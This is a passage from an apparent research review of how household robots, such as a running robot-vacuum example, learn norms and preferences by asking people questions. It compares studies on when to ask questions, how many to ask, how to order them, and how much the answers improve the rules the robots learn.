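The 24 teachers disagreed about who should decide when Simon asks questions. When they had to choose between occasional questions, which Simon timed himself, and questions by invitation, 8 chose the first and 16 the second. If people had no preference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 15% of the time. On a scale from 1 (the teacher had complete control) to 7 (Simon did), the mode with questions every turn averaged 4.46, significantly closer to Simon's end than any other mode. One person found this mode "really easy because I didn't have to think", while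 others felt bombarded. Some thought the occasional questions seemed random. Questions by invitation drew the fewest complaints, but they took longer, and some people forgot to invite questions.

Forgetting to invite questions would be a bigger problem for the vacuum. Someone who says "Don't vacuum here" wants to get back to work and is unlikely to add "Do you have any questions?" A robot that waits for an invitation might never learn where the norm applies. It could turn on a light or send a message to show that it has a question and let the resident choose when to hear it.

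Simon's teachers could ignore its questions, and sometimes did. They answered the largest share when Simon asked every turn, although Cakmak and colleagues had expected them to answer a larger share when it asked less often. The other two modes probably had lower answer rates because they produced more pointless questions. Simon could ask for only one shape to change at a time, so it sometimes needed two requests to get a useful example, and the first taught it nothing. Most of the occasional questions that people declined were these first requests. When Simon's questions were useful, people declined a larger share from the version that asked every turn. The researchers also suspect that teachers who had been in charge from the start were reluctant to let Simon take over.

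### During the task or afterwards

The user study of EgoAsk, the smart-glasses system, compared three approaches: the robot asked questions during tidying, asked them afterward, or asked nothing and let people decide what to tell it about the objects. Hu and colleagues asked 18 people aged 19 to 33 to tidy three sets of five everyday objects in a laboratory furnished like a home, and to treat the objects as their own. Each person completed one round with each approach, and the researchers varied the order. The robot could ask up to three questions per object, or 15 per round.

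| Average rating (1 to 7, higher is worse) | No robot questions | Questions afterwards | Questions during tidying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall workload | 3.13 | 3.01 | 3.09 |
| Burden of working out what to teach | 4.67 | 2.87 | 2.72 |
| Need to recall how they had handled an object | 3.94 | 5.33 | 3.56 |
| Interruption | 2.52 | 2.28 | 3.20 |
| **Number of people (of 18)** | | | |
| Ranked it first | 2 | 5 | 11 |
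| Ranked it last | 11 | 3 | 4 |

Overall workload did not differ significantly, but the robot's questions significantly reduced the burden of working out what to teach, regardless of when it asked them. One person had never thought to explain what different cups were for. Another said that how and where an object was normally used were things "I basically wouldn't say on my own". Residents may similarly leave out the conditions of a norm.

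The evidence on interruption is weaker. Questions asked during tidying had the worst average score for interruption, but a test across all three approaches found no significant difference. A direct comparison with questions asked afterwards was only just significant (p = 0.046). Slow software also caused some of the interruption, since questions about one object could arrive after the person had moved on to the next.

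In interviews, people gave several reasons for liking questions during the task. One found it easier to answer with the object in hand. Another preferred a few interruptions to worrying later about what the robot had missed. A third enjoyed chatting while tidying and felt more interrupted by questions that came afterwards. People who preferred questions afterwards wanted to finish the job and then answer in comfort. One of them found the reasons for each placement clearer once everything was in place. One person preferred to teach without questions because only a few objects seemed worth asking about.

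The ratings for recall suggest that the vacuum should ask soon after the correction. A week later, the resident may not remember whether she was on a call when she objected. If the robot has to wait, it should remind her of the circumstances: "On Tuesday you told me to stop vacuuming while you were at your desk. Does that go for the kitchen too?" Hu and colleagues similarly suggest that, with the person's permission, a system save details of what they were doing and show those details when it asks later. However, tidying five objects takes little concentration, so the study probably understates how disruptive a question would be for someone with a deadline.

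Another experiment, in *ProCompNav* (Kwon, Lee and colleagues, 2026), used a simulated robot that looks for a particular object, such as the one cabinet the user has in mind, and asks questions to tell it apart from similar ones. Fourteen of 20 people preferred to get all the questions together instead of spread through the search, though if people had no real preference, chance would produce a split this uneven about 12% of the time. People also answered slightly faster when the questions came together, with a median of 5.28 seconds per question against 6.27.

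The two studies are compatible. A person who wants a certain cabinet knows which one throughout the search, so the questions are no harder to answer later. In the tidying study, people had to explain things they had just done and might forget. The vacuum can therefore save a question such as "Does that apply at weekends too?" for a quiet moment, but it should ask any question about what bothered the resident soon afterwards.

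### Easier questions, in an easier order

Kwon and colleagues also compared yes/no questions with open ones. All 20 participants preferred the yes/no questions and answered them faster, with a median time of 2.69 seconds compared with 9.25 for the open questions. The extra time probably went more to thinking than to giving the answer, because 89% of the replies to the open questions had three words or fewer.

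Answering one yes/no question a day, at 2.69 seconds each, would take about 16 minutes a year. So if people tire of a household robot's questions, answering time is unlikely to be the main reason. Interruptions, and the effort of getting back to work afterwards, probably matter more.

People who are tired of questions may also answer carelessly, and a wrong answer does more harm than no answer. In Kwon and colleagues' simulations, the robot reached the right object in 23.7% of searches, and it failed mostly because it never came across the object. Its success rate fell to 21.2% when the simulated user replied "I don't know" to 20% of the questions, and to 17.1% when the user answered 20% of them wrongly. A robot should therefore make questions easy to skip, as EgoAsk does, and wait before asking about the same thing again.

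The order of the questions also matters. Suppose the vacuum also files paperwork and is unsure about several norms. If it always asked the most informative question next, it might ask about vacuuming in the study, then about letters in the kitchen, then about vacuuming again. The resident would have to think about a new situation each time. In *Teacher-Aware Active Robot Learning*, Racca, Oulasvirta and Kyrki (2019) argue that a robot that considers only its own learning can slow its teacher down or cause more mistakes.

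One study compared three ways of choosing questions. The first always asked about whatever the robot was most uncertain about. The second tried to minimise the teacher's workload by making each question follow naturally from the last. The third was a hybrid of the two. The study tested all three in simulation, then had 26 people answer questions from NAO, a small humanoid robot. The hybrid was a good compromise between how well the robot learned and how much work people felt they were doing. Racca's thesis, *Teacher-Learner Interaction for Robot Active Learning* (2020), adds that the choice of strategy affected people's error rates and response times as well as their workload.

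A robot that changes the subject too often could learn less from each answer. The vacuum could ask all its questions about one norm before moving to the next, unless another norm is urgent.

### Questions unrelated to the current task

A robot can also use a conversation to ask about something it will need only later. *Opportunistic Active Learning for Grounding Natural Language Descriptions* (Thomason, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2017) tested this with a wheeled robot that had to work out which of four objects a person was describing. If the person described "a blue cylinder", a task-focused version asked three questions about "blue" and "cylinder" before guessing. An inquisitive version asked five questions, and could ask about any word it had heard from earlier participants. It might point to an object on another table and ask whether the person would call it "heavy".

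Thirty students and university employees took part in three rounds, with five different people for each version in each round. In the first round, neither version had heard any words before, so they differed only in the number of questions. People did not complain more about too many questions from the inquisitive version. In the second round, when the inquisitive version could also ask about unrelated words, they complained slightly more. This suggests that relevance matters more to people than whether a robot asks three questions or five, but in such small groups, one person's complaints could have produced the difference.

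In the third round, both versions asked three relevant questions, but the inquisitive one still identified the right object more often because of what it had learned earlier. Across the rounds, people also rated it as more fun and were more willing to use a robot like it at home. The unrelated questions helped because 46 of the 70 words people used in the last round had appeared in earlier rounds. A question from the vacuum about an unused guest room would not have this benefit.

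The people who answered unrelated questions in the second round did not benefit from them, because different people took part in the third. A resident would benefit from her own answers, so she might be more patient, provided she knows what the question is for. *Jointly Improving Parsing and Perception for Natural Language Commands through Human-Robot Dialog* (Thomason, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2020), by many of the same researchers, describes a later agent that gives people a reason for its questions. It says that it is still learning some words and will ask a few questions before it continues. The vacuum could similarly say, "I'm cleaning the kitchen tomorrow, so I'd like to check something now."

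### How many questions are too many

Engineers often measure human effort by the number of questions a robot asks. *ASKDAGGER* (2025), a paper on robots that learn by imitating people, calls human effort a bottleneck and describes earlier methods that tried to reduce the number of queries. Counting questions is simple, but it gives easy and disruptive questions the same weight, as a daily question budget does.

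Many systems also limit how many questions the robot may ask. These limits were mostly the designers' guesses:

| Study | What the robot was learning | Limit | Did the researchers compare limits with people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ayub and Wagner | What it may do in different places | 3 per location | No |
| Thomason and colleagues (2017) | Words that describe objects | 3 or 5 per guess | Yes, but in one round the version with 5 also asked unrelated questions |
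| Thomason and colleagues (2020) | Words that describe objects | 3 per conversation | No |
| Kwon and colleagues | Which object a person wants | 4 per search | No |
| Hu and colleagues | Facts about belongings | 3 per object | No |

None of these studies shows that people lose patience at the fourth question, although the number three appears often. To test for such a limit, researchers would need to vary the number of questions, going well beyond five, while keeping their difficulty, timing and relevance the same.

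There is even less evidence about repetition. The 2020 system cannot ask two questions in a row to confirm the same detail, such as "You want me to go to room 1?" followed by the same question about room 2. It can ask an open question about any one detail at most twice, and then it shows a list of options instead. Thomason and colleagues also let it ask about at most eight objects in each training phase, to reduce "user fatigue". These precautions are sensible, but they don't measure how much repetition people tolerate.

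Repetition could be a particular problem for norms, because permissions can change and have to be checked again. At the rate calculated earlier for the empty kitchen, a robot would ask the same question about 18 times a year. If the robots in one home had 30 permissions to check this often, they would average 1.5 questions a day, even if they had nothing new to learn. Listing several permissions in one message and asking whether any has changed would probably be less annoying, though people may approve a long list without reading it.

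### From one session to months at home

No published study seems to have followed households for weeks or months while varying how many questions a robot asked them. Ayub, Mehta and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Human Users Teach a Continual Learning Robot in Repeated Interactions?*, studied how people teach a robot over repeated sessions, but not how many questions they will accept. *Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans* (2021) says that people who provide data for machine learning get fatigued, and that people under a heavier mental load are more easily distracted and do worse at their tasks. Both points come from earlier research, and neither is specific to household robots.

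Researchers can ask about fatigue directly. The questionnaire in *Learning to Plan in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) includes the item "How tired did you get as trials went on?" Answers after one session would not predict how people feel about a robot they live with, but researchers could ask people with a robot at home the same question every week.

Short studies may make questions look more welcome than they would be at home. The participants had set time aside to take part, and many had never used such a robot before. Some enjoyed Simon's questions as a novelty, which may wear off. The good impression made by software that asks what people mean could fade too. In *Is That Clear?* (2026), people who answered a chat assistant's clarifying questions felt better understood and were more satisfied than without the questions. However, they didn't rate its responses as significantly more useful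 (5.6 against 5.4 out of 7), and their trust in it did not differ significantly. If they were more satisfied mainly because the assistant had asked, that satisfaction might not last once they had answered many more questions.

People might also accept more questions at home than in the EgoAsk study, where the objects didn't really belong to the participants and the robot never used what they taught it. A resident who answers a question about the kitchen can see the result the next day, when the vacuum cleans the floor or stays away from her call.

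The robot should also need to ask less as it learns. In the 2020 study by Thomason and colleagues, the agent asked fewer questions after training and got higher usability ratings. But the trained agent also understood language better, so the ratings don't show that people liked it for asking fewer questions. The raters were crowdworkers in short online conversations, and their ratings don't show that one person would stay patient through months of training.

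Until there are longer studies, a robot could estimate its own household's tolerance by recording how often people answer, how long they take, and whether they tell it to stop asking. A resident may not answer a question because she didn't hear it, but if she regularly skips questions while she is in the room, the robot should raise the penalty it assigns to asking. If it raised this penalty from 0.2 to 0.6, with a penalty of 10 for a violation, it would still ask about the empty kitchen, where the chance of a violation is 10%, but it would stop asking where the chance was 3%.

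The estimate would have to allow for differences within a home, since one resident may enjoy questions that another finds intrusive. One participant in the EgoAsk study wanted a way to pause the questions when busy, and a household robot should offer this. While its questions are paused, the vacuum should avoid places where a violation would be serious and leave a note of which floors it hasn't cleaned and why.

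## How much questions improve the rules robots learn

A question helps a robot learn a norm if the robot judges more situations correctly afterwards. Rule accuracy is the share of situations in which the robot's judgment matches the true norm.

The vacuum example has four situations: the study or the kitchen, empty or with someone working. Suppose they count equally and the robot chooses the more probable verdict in each. Before it asks anything, it is certain to be right about the study with someone working, because that is where the resident objected. Its chance of being right is 0.50 for the empty study, 0.60 for the kitchen with someone working and 0.90 for the empty kitchen. Its average chance of being right is therefore 0.75.

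| Questions answered | Expected rule accuracy | Chance that the most probable candidate is the true norm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| Empty kitchen | 0.825 | 0.50 |
| Empty study | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Kitchen, someone working | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Empty study, then kitchen with someone working | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The first good question raises accuracy from 0.75 to 0.90, and the second raises it to 1.00. If 5% of answers are wrong, the best first question raises accuracy to 0.88 instead of 0.90.

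Robots that make different kinds of errors can have the same accuracy. A vacuum that stays out of every room has an expected accuracy of 0.50, and so does one that cleans every room, but only the second disturbs the resident by starting up beside their desk. Researchers should therefore count overgeneralisation and undergeneralisation separately, but few do.

### Adding questions to corrections

CRAFT gives the clearest measurement of what questions add, because Zhang and colleagues ran the same learners with and without questions. In their main study, simulated robots worked at 150 newly generated sites, each with its own unstated requirement about which object to move or where to put it. A program gave all the feedback. It first told the robot which actions were acceptable in four practice jobs. The robot then did 36 scored jobs, in which it could ask at most three questions and lost 0.5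 points for each. Each answer covered every action available in the current job.

The researchers compared their full system, the scope ladder, with a memory that relied only on the most similar past cases. They ran the comparison once with a new situation in every job and once with about 62% of jobs repeating an earlier situation.

| Learner | Score per job (new / repeated) | Wrong actions per 100 jobs (new / repeated) | Questions per 36 jobs (new / repeated) |
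|---|---|---|---|
| Memory alone | 0.490 / 0.597 | 15.1 / 9.4 | none |
| Memory alone, with questions | 0.532 / 0.651 | 13.0 / 7.1 | 2.79 / 2.15 |
| Scope ladder | 0.564 / 0.650 | 12.4 / 6.9 | none |
| Scope ladder, with questions | 0.583 / 0.681 | 11.1 / 5.2 | 1.65 / 1.31 |

Questions helped both learners slightly. In new situations, the scope ladder asked an average of 1.65 questions over 36 jobs, and took about one more acceptable action and half a wrong action fewer than it did without questions. Memory alone asked 2.79 questions, and took about two more acceptable actions and three-quarters of a wrong action fewer. Before subtracting the 0.5-point penalty per question, each question added about 0.9 points to the ladder's score and 1.0 to the score of memory alone. In repeated situations, each question added about 1.4 points for either learner, presumably because the robot could reuse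 the answer when the same scene came back.

How the robot generalised mattered more than whether it asked questions. In new situations, the ladder without questions scored higher than memory with them (0.564 against 0.532), and in repeated situations the two scored about the same. A robot that already learns a lot from each correction has less left to ask about, and memory alone gained slightly more from asking than the ladder did, by about 0.02 points per job.

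Even with questions, the ladder scored far below the 0.864 that a robot that knew the true requirement got in new situations. This was partly because Zhang and colleagues had deliberately removed the true rule and its whole family of rules from the ladder's list of candidates, so no answers could have led the robot to it. Perception also limited the score. In a separate study, they gave a simpler version of the ladder the true facts about each scene instead of what its camera had picked up, and its score in new situations rose from 0.551 to 0.682, several times the gain from asking questions. A vacuum that often fails to notice someone working may therefore benefit more from a better sensor than from asking better questions.

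The question selector that took scope into account may have brought no improvement because CRAFT's robot can ask only about the scene in front of it, so the selector can change when the robot asks but not what it asks about. A robot vacuum can ask about the kitchen while it is in the study, so it has more to gain from choosing its questions well.

Asking questions after errors didn't help when rules changed either. Rule changes were especially hard for the ladder in repeated situations, because it reused verdicts from before the change. After a change in these situations, the ladder scored 0.298 without questions, and memory alone scored 0.317. With questions, the two learners scored about the same. In new situations, where there were no outdated verdicts to reuse, the ladder with questions scored 0.167 higher after a change than memory with questions.

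One remedy that needed no questions was for the robot to respond to an objection by deleting its old approvals of the same action in scenes that looked the same. After the requirement changed, this raised the ladder's score by 0.027, which closed about 5% of the gap to a robot that knew the new requirement.

### Comparisons with language-model agents

Zhang and colleagues also compared the ladder with three agents built on a language model, gpt-6.1-sol. One agent kept past examples and wrote itself notes. The other two adapted published systems: DROC, which turns corrections into a list of constraints, and CarryOn, which keeps separate memories of the user and the scene. A simulated robot pushed coloured blocks and cups across a table in six sequences of 20 scored jobs. In three of the sequences, the requirement changed partway through without warning. All the methods used the same rule for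 asking questions. They asked when they were unsure whether their best action was acceptable, at most three times per sequence.

| Method | Acceptable jobs (of 120) | Wrong actions attempted | Questions | Decisions that ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope ladder, first set of scenes | 96 | 13 | 6 | 0 |
| Agent with examples and notes | 94 | 9 | 11 | 7 |
| DROC adaptation | 93 | 13 | 12 | 0 |
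| Scope ladder, second set of scenes | 96 | 12 | 7 | 0 |
| CarryOn adaptation | 90 | 9 | 17 | 9 |

All three agents asked more questions than the ladder, and two of them, the agent with notes and the CarryOn adaptation, made fewer wrong moves. In the 30 jobs after a change in requirements, they made four and five wrong moves respectively, compared with nine for the ladder in both cases.

No agent ran both with and without questions, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the extra questions from that of the language model's judgement. The time limit also affects the comparison, because an agent that fails to decide within 60 seconds does nothing and so can't make a wrong move.

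Which method scores higher can depend on how many points are deducted for each question. If each acceptable job earns a point and each completed wrong action loses one, the agent with notes beats the ladder by 86 to 84 when questions carry no penalty. The two tie when the penalty is 0.4 points per question, and the ladder leads by 78 to 75 when it is 1 point. The CarryOn adaptation scored lower than the ladder at any penalty. Each comparison used six sequences, so all of these differences could easily be due to chance.

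### What Pepper learned from thirty questions

CRAFT's robots learned where objects should go, whereas in Ayub and Wagner's experiment, the robot Pepper asked an experimenter about norms. Pepper could ask up to 30 random questions across ten locations. The questions were about 30 permissions, one for each of Pepper's six actions in each of five kinds of place.

Pepper ended up with 24 of the 30 permissions. Six of these had intervals that recorded conflicting answers. Each of those six took at least two questions, so Pepper must have used all 30 questions. Therefore, whenever Pepper asked about the same permission in a second place of the same kind, it got a different answer from the first.

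That casts doubt on the other 18 permissions, which Pepper treated as certain after a single answer. Some would probably have changed if it had asked again. The experimenter based the answers on earlier surveys of norms, in which people often disagreed, so the conflicts may reflect differences of opinion more than differences between libraries. A robot that never repeated a question could have covered all 30 permissions, but it would have recorded them all as certain and found no conflicts.

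Ayub and Wagner's experiment shows that a Pepper robot can collect context-specific permissions by asking people, at about ten seconds for three questions. How often those permissions are right is unknown, because Ayub and Wagner didn't check the finished list against the norms people actually hold or test it in an eleventh place. The 80% accuracy they report is for recognising places, not for judging what is permissible there. They also had no baseline, since a Pepper that asked nothing would have had no norms at all.

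### Writing the answers down as rules

Hyk and Saisubramanian (2026), in *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making*, did measure accuracy after questions, though for preferences and not norms. Their system, CLIPR, uses a language model to choose between options such as iced tea and hot coffee when someone asks for a drink. It works in five steps:

1. The model reads example requests that don't reveal the user's choices. It looks for features that vary between the options and that the conversation hasn't settled, such as whether a drink is hot or cold.
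2. It asks about one of these features. It repeats this until it judges that it knows enough or reaches its question limit.
3. It writes a numbered list of rules, such as "Always serve drinks cold."
4. It makes decisions using the list. After each one, the user accepts it or names the option they wanted.
5. If accuracy falls unusually far below its average, the model may ask another question and propose a revised list. It adopts the revision only if it would have done at least as well on the recent decisions.

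Hyk and Saisubramanian first tested CLIPR using another language model to simulate the user. The table compares CLIPR with a model given no information about the user, and with the questioning method from Li and colleagues' experiment, which keeps the raw conversation instead of writing rules.

| Type of request | No information about the user | Questions, raw conversation | CLIPR |
|---|---|---|---|
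| Kitchen tasks | 50.3% | 64.0% | 83.3% |
| Putting objects away | 28.0% | 33.8% | 47.8% |
| Fetching objects | 30.8% | 60.3% | 67.1% |

Questions improved accuracy in all three cases, and CLIPR improved it further. The written rules probably account for some of that further gain, but CLIPR also got feedback on its decisions and could ask again when it did badly. Questions weren't always necessary. On the kitchen tasks, a model that saw ten examples with the user's choices filled in reached 82.8% without asking anything, but the same approach reached only 27.4% on fetching.

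Thirty people aged 18 to 30 then tried three methods on kitchen requests, working from a fixed set of preferences. CLIPR and the raw-conversation method could each begin with up to five open questions, while the third method learned from corrections. On 14 requests similar to the examples, CLIPR was correct 84.0% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the raw conversation and 61.4% for corrections. The results were much closer on 41 less familiar requests, with CLIPR at 87.3%, the raw conversation at 85.3% and corrections at 80.5%. On these, CLIPR was significantly better than corrections but not the raw conversation.

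The user study had no condition without user feedback. But in a simulated run on the same requests, a model given no information about the user got 78.7% of the less familiar ones right, which leaves little room for questions to improve accuracy. That run also suggests how much simulated answers can overstate a method's accuracy. With a language model playing the user, CLIPR scored 94.6% on the familiar requests and 97.6% on the others, at least ten points higher than with people.

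An advantage of a written list is that the user can read it, and 29 of the 30 participants agreed that CLIPR's rules represented their preferences accurately. But people may not notice small changes in scope. In an excerpt from the study published by Hyk and Saisubramanian, the user says to avoid caffeine after 2 p.m., but CLIPR writes a rule to avoid it after lunch. If the user finished lunch at 1 p.m., the rule would forbid caffeine for an hour when the user allowed it.

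The check in step 5 wouldn't necessarily catch this, because it compares the old and new lists only on recent decisions. If nobody has asked for a drink between one and two, both versions pass. The check does catch some bad revisions, though. When the simulated user deliberately gave misleading answers, it rejected 25 of 33 proposed revisions, and accuracy was 1.8 to 11.1 percentage points higher than without the check.

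### Asking about a fact to identify the rule

A robot can sometimes work out which rule a teacher's correction refers to without asking about the rule. Appelgren and Lascarides (2019), in *Learning Plans by Acquiring Grounded Linguistic Meanings from Corrections*, studied a simulated agent that stacks coloured blocks under rules it doesn't know. When it breaks a rule, a simulated teacher says something like "No, put red blocks on blue blocks." That could mean that every red block must sit on a blue one, or that every blue block must have a red one on top. The correction leaves the rule's scope open, much as "Don't vacuum here" does.

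The abstract of that paper mentions clarification questions, but the agent in it asks none. It uses the situation to interpret the teacher's words. When the teacher points at the tower, the agent must have broken the first rule if the top block is red, or the second if the block underneath is blue. The agent also has to learn what the colour words mean as it goes, so at first it is often unsure of both the colours and the rule.

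The researchers compared an agent that used the words of a correction with one that ignored them and learned only from "no" and the pointing. When two rules fitted a correction, the second agent deliberately tried to break one of them to see whether the teacher would object. The agent that used the words made fewer mistakes on all four sets of rules, each tested on 50 towers. This shows that understanding the words of a correction helps, but not whether asking about them does.

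In a follow-up paper, *Coherence, Symbol Grounding and Interactive Task Learning* (Appelgren and Lascarides, 2019), the agent asks a question such as "Is the top block red?" when it is too unsure which rule was broken. Either answer identifies the rule, and the teacher only has to look at a block, not think about the rule's wording. In the journal version, *Interactive Task Learning via Embodied Corrective Feedback* (Appelgren and Lascarides, 2020), the agent asks if it can't identify the broken rule with a probability above 0.7.

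Neither paper measures how much the questions improve the rules a robot learns. The follow-up varied whether the teacher referred back to earlier corrections ("that is wrong for the same reason") and whether the agent learned from the teacher's silence. Learning from silence significantly reduced mistakes, but this teacher never overlooked one, which can't be expected of people teaching a household robot. None of the journal version's four experiments compares agents that can ask questions with agents that can't.

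The method could still help a vacuum that can't sense whether someone is working. After the correction, it could ask, "Are you working at the moment?" A "no" would rule out both candidates that mention work, since neither would have forbidden vacuuming just then. The question is less reliable than it is with blocks, because a "yes" would rule out none of the four candidates, but the resident can answer it without thinking about any other room.

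### Why the gains differ

These studies differ in almost everything that affects the size of a gain.

| Study | What the learner had to learn | Who answered | What the researchers counted | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, main study | Where objects should go | A program | Acceptable minus wrong actions, less the cost of questions | The same learner without questions |
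| Zhang and colleagues, agents | Which object to push | A program | Acceptable jobs, wrong moves and questions | Other learners that could ask |
| Ayub and Wagner | Permissions in different places | An experimenter | Permissions the robot stored | Nothing |
| Hyk and Saisubramanian, simulation | Household preferences | A language model | Correct decisions | Several methods, including one with no information about the user |
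| Hyk and Saisubramanian, user study | Kitchen preferences | 30 people | Correct decisions and ratings of effort | Two other methods that used people's feedback |
| Appelgren and Lascarides, follow-up | Rules for stacking blocks | A program | Corrected actions | Other versions of the same agent |

How much questions help probably depends most on what information the robot already has. CRAFT's robots had gone through four fully explained jobs before they could ask anything, and they got a verdict on every action they completed. CLIPR's improvement of 33 percentage points in the kitchen tasks was over a model that had no information about the user. The vacuum shows the same effect on a small scale, with a good question adding 0.15 to accuracy when it comes first and 0.10 when it comes second.

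Some answers also cover more cases than others. "Cold, always" applies to every later request for a drink, whereas an answer in CRAFT describes a single scene, and the robot has to work out what that implies elsewhere. This suggests that a question about scope should improve a norm more than a question about one case, provided the person answers it correctly, but no study here tested that for norms.

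Some of the difference comes from how the results are scored. CRAFT's score subtracts a penalty for each question, and without it the ladder's gain in new situations would be about 0.042 points per job instead of 0.019. Hyk and Saisubramanian do not penalize questions. APRICOT, the system that sorts groceries, was counted as successful only if it found a preference equivalent to the true one, which is harder than making mostly correct decisions.

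None of these experiments compared the same robot with and without scope questions while people answered about their own norms. It is therefore still unknown how much improvement a household could expect.

The question counts also don't show how much work the answers would be, because each answer in CRAFT covers several actions. In the comparison with the note-taking agent, the ladder's six questions produced 22 separate verdicts, and the agent's eleven produced 41. Adding the practice jobs and the ordinary feedback after each completed action brings the totals to 208 and 217. The agent asked almost twice as many questions as the ladder but would need only 4% more verdicts from a person.

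CLIPR's question count leaves out even more of the user's work. CLIPR may ask only a handful of questions, but the user must also check every decision and name a better option when one is wrong. Over a few weeks, that would take far more time than answering the questions.

Zhang and colleagues recommend that future studies with people compare single yes/no verdicts with answers that cover every available action, and measure time and effort directly. Participants in Hyk and Saisubramanian's study rated CLIPR as less work than the method that learned from their corrections.
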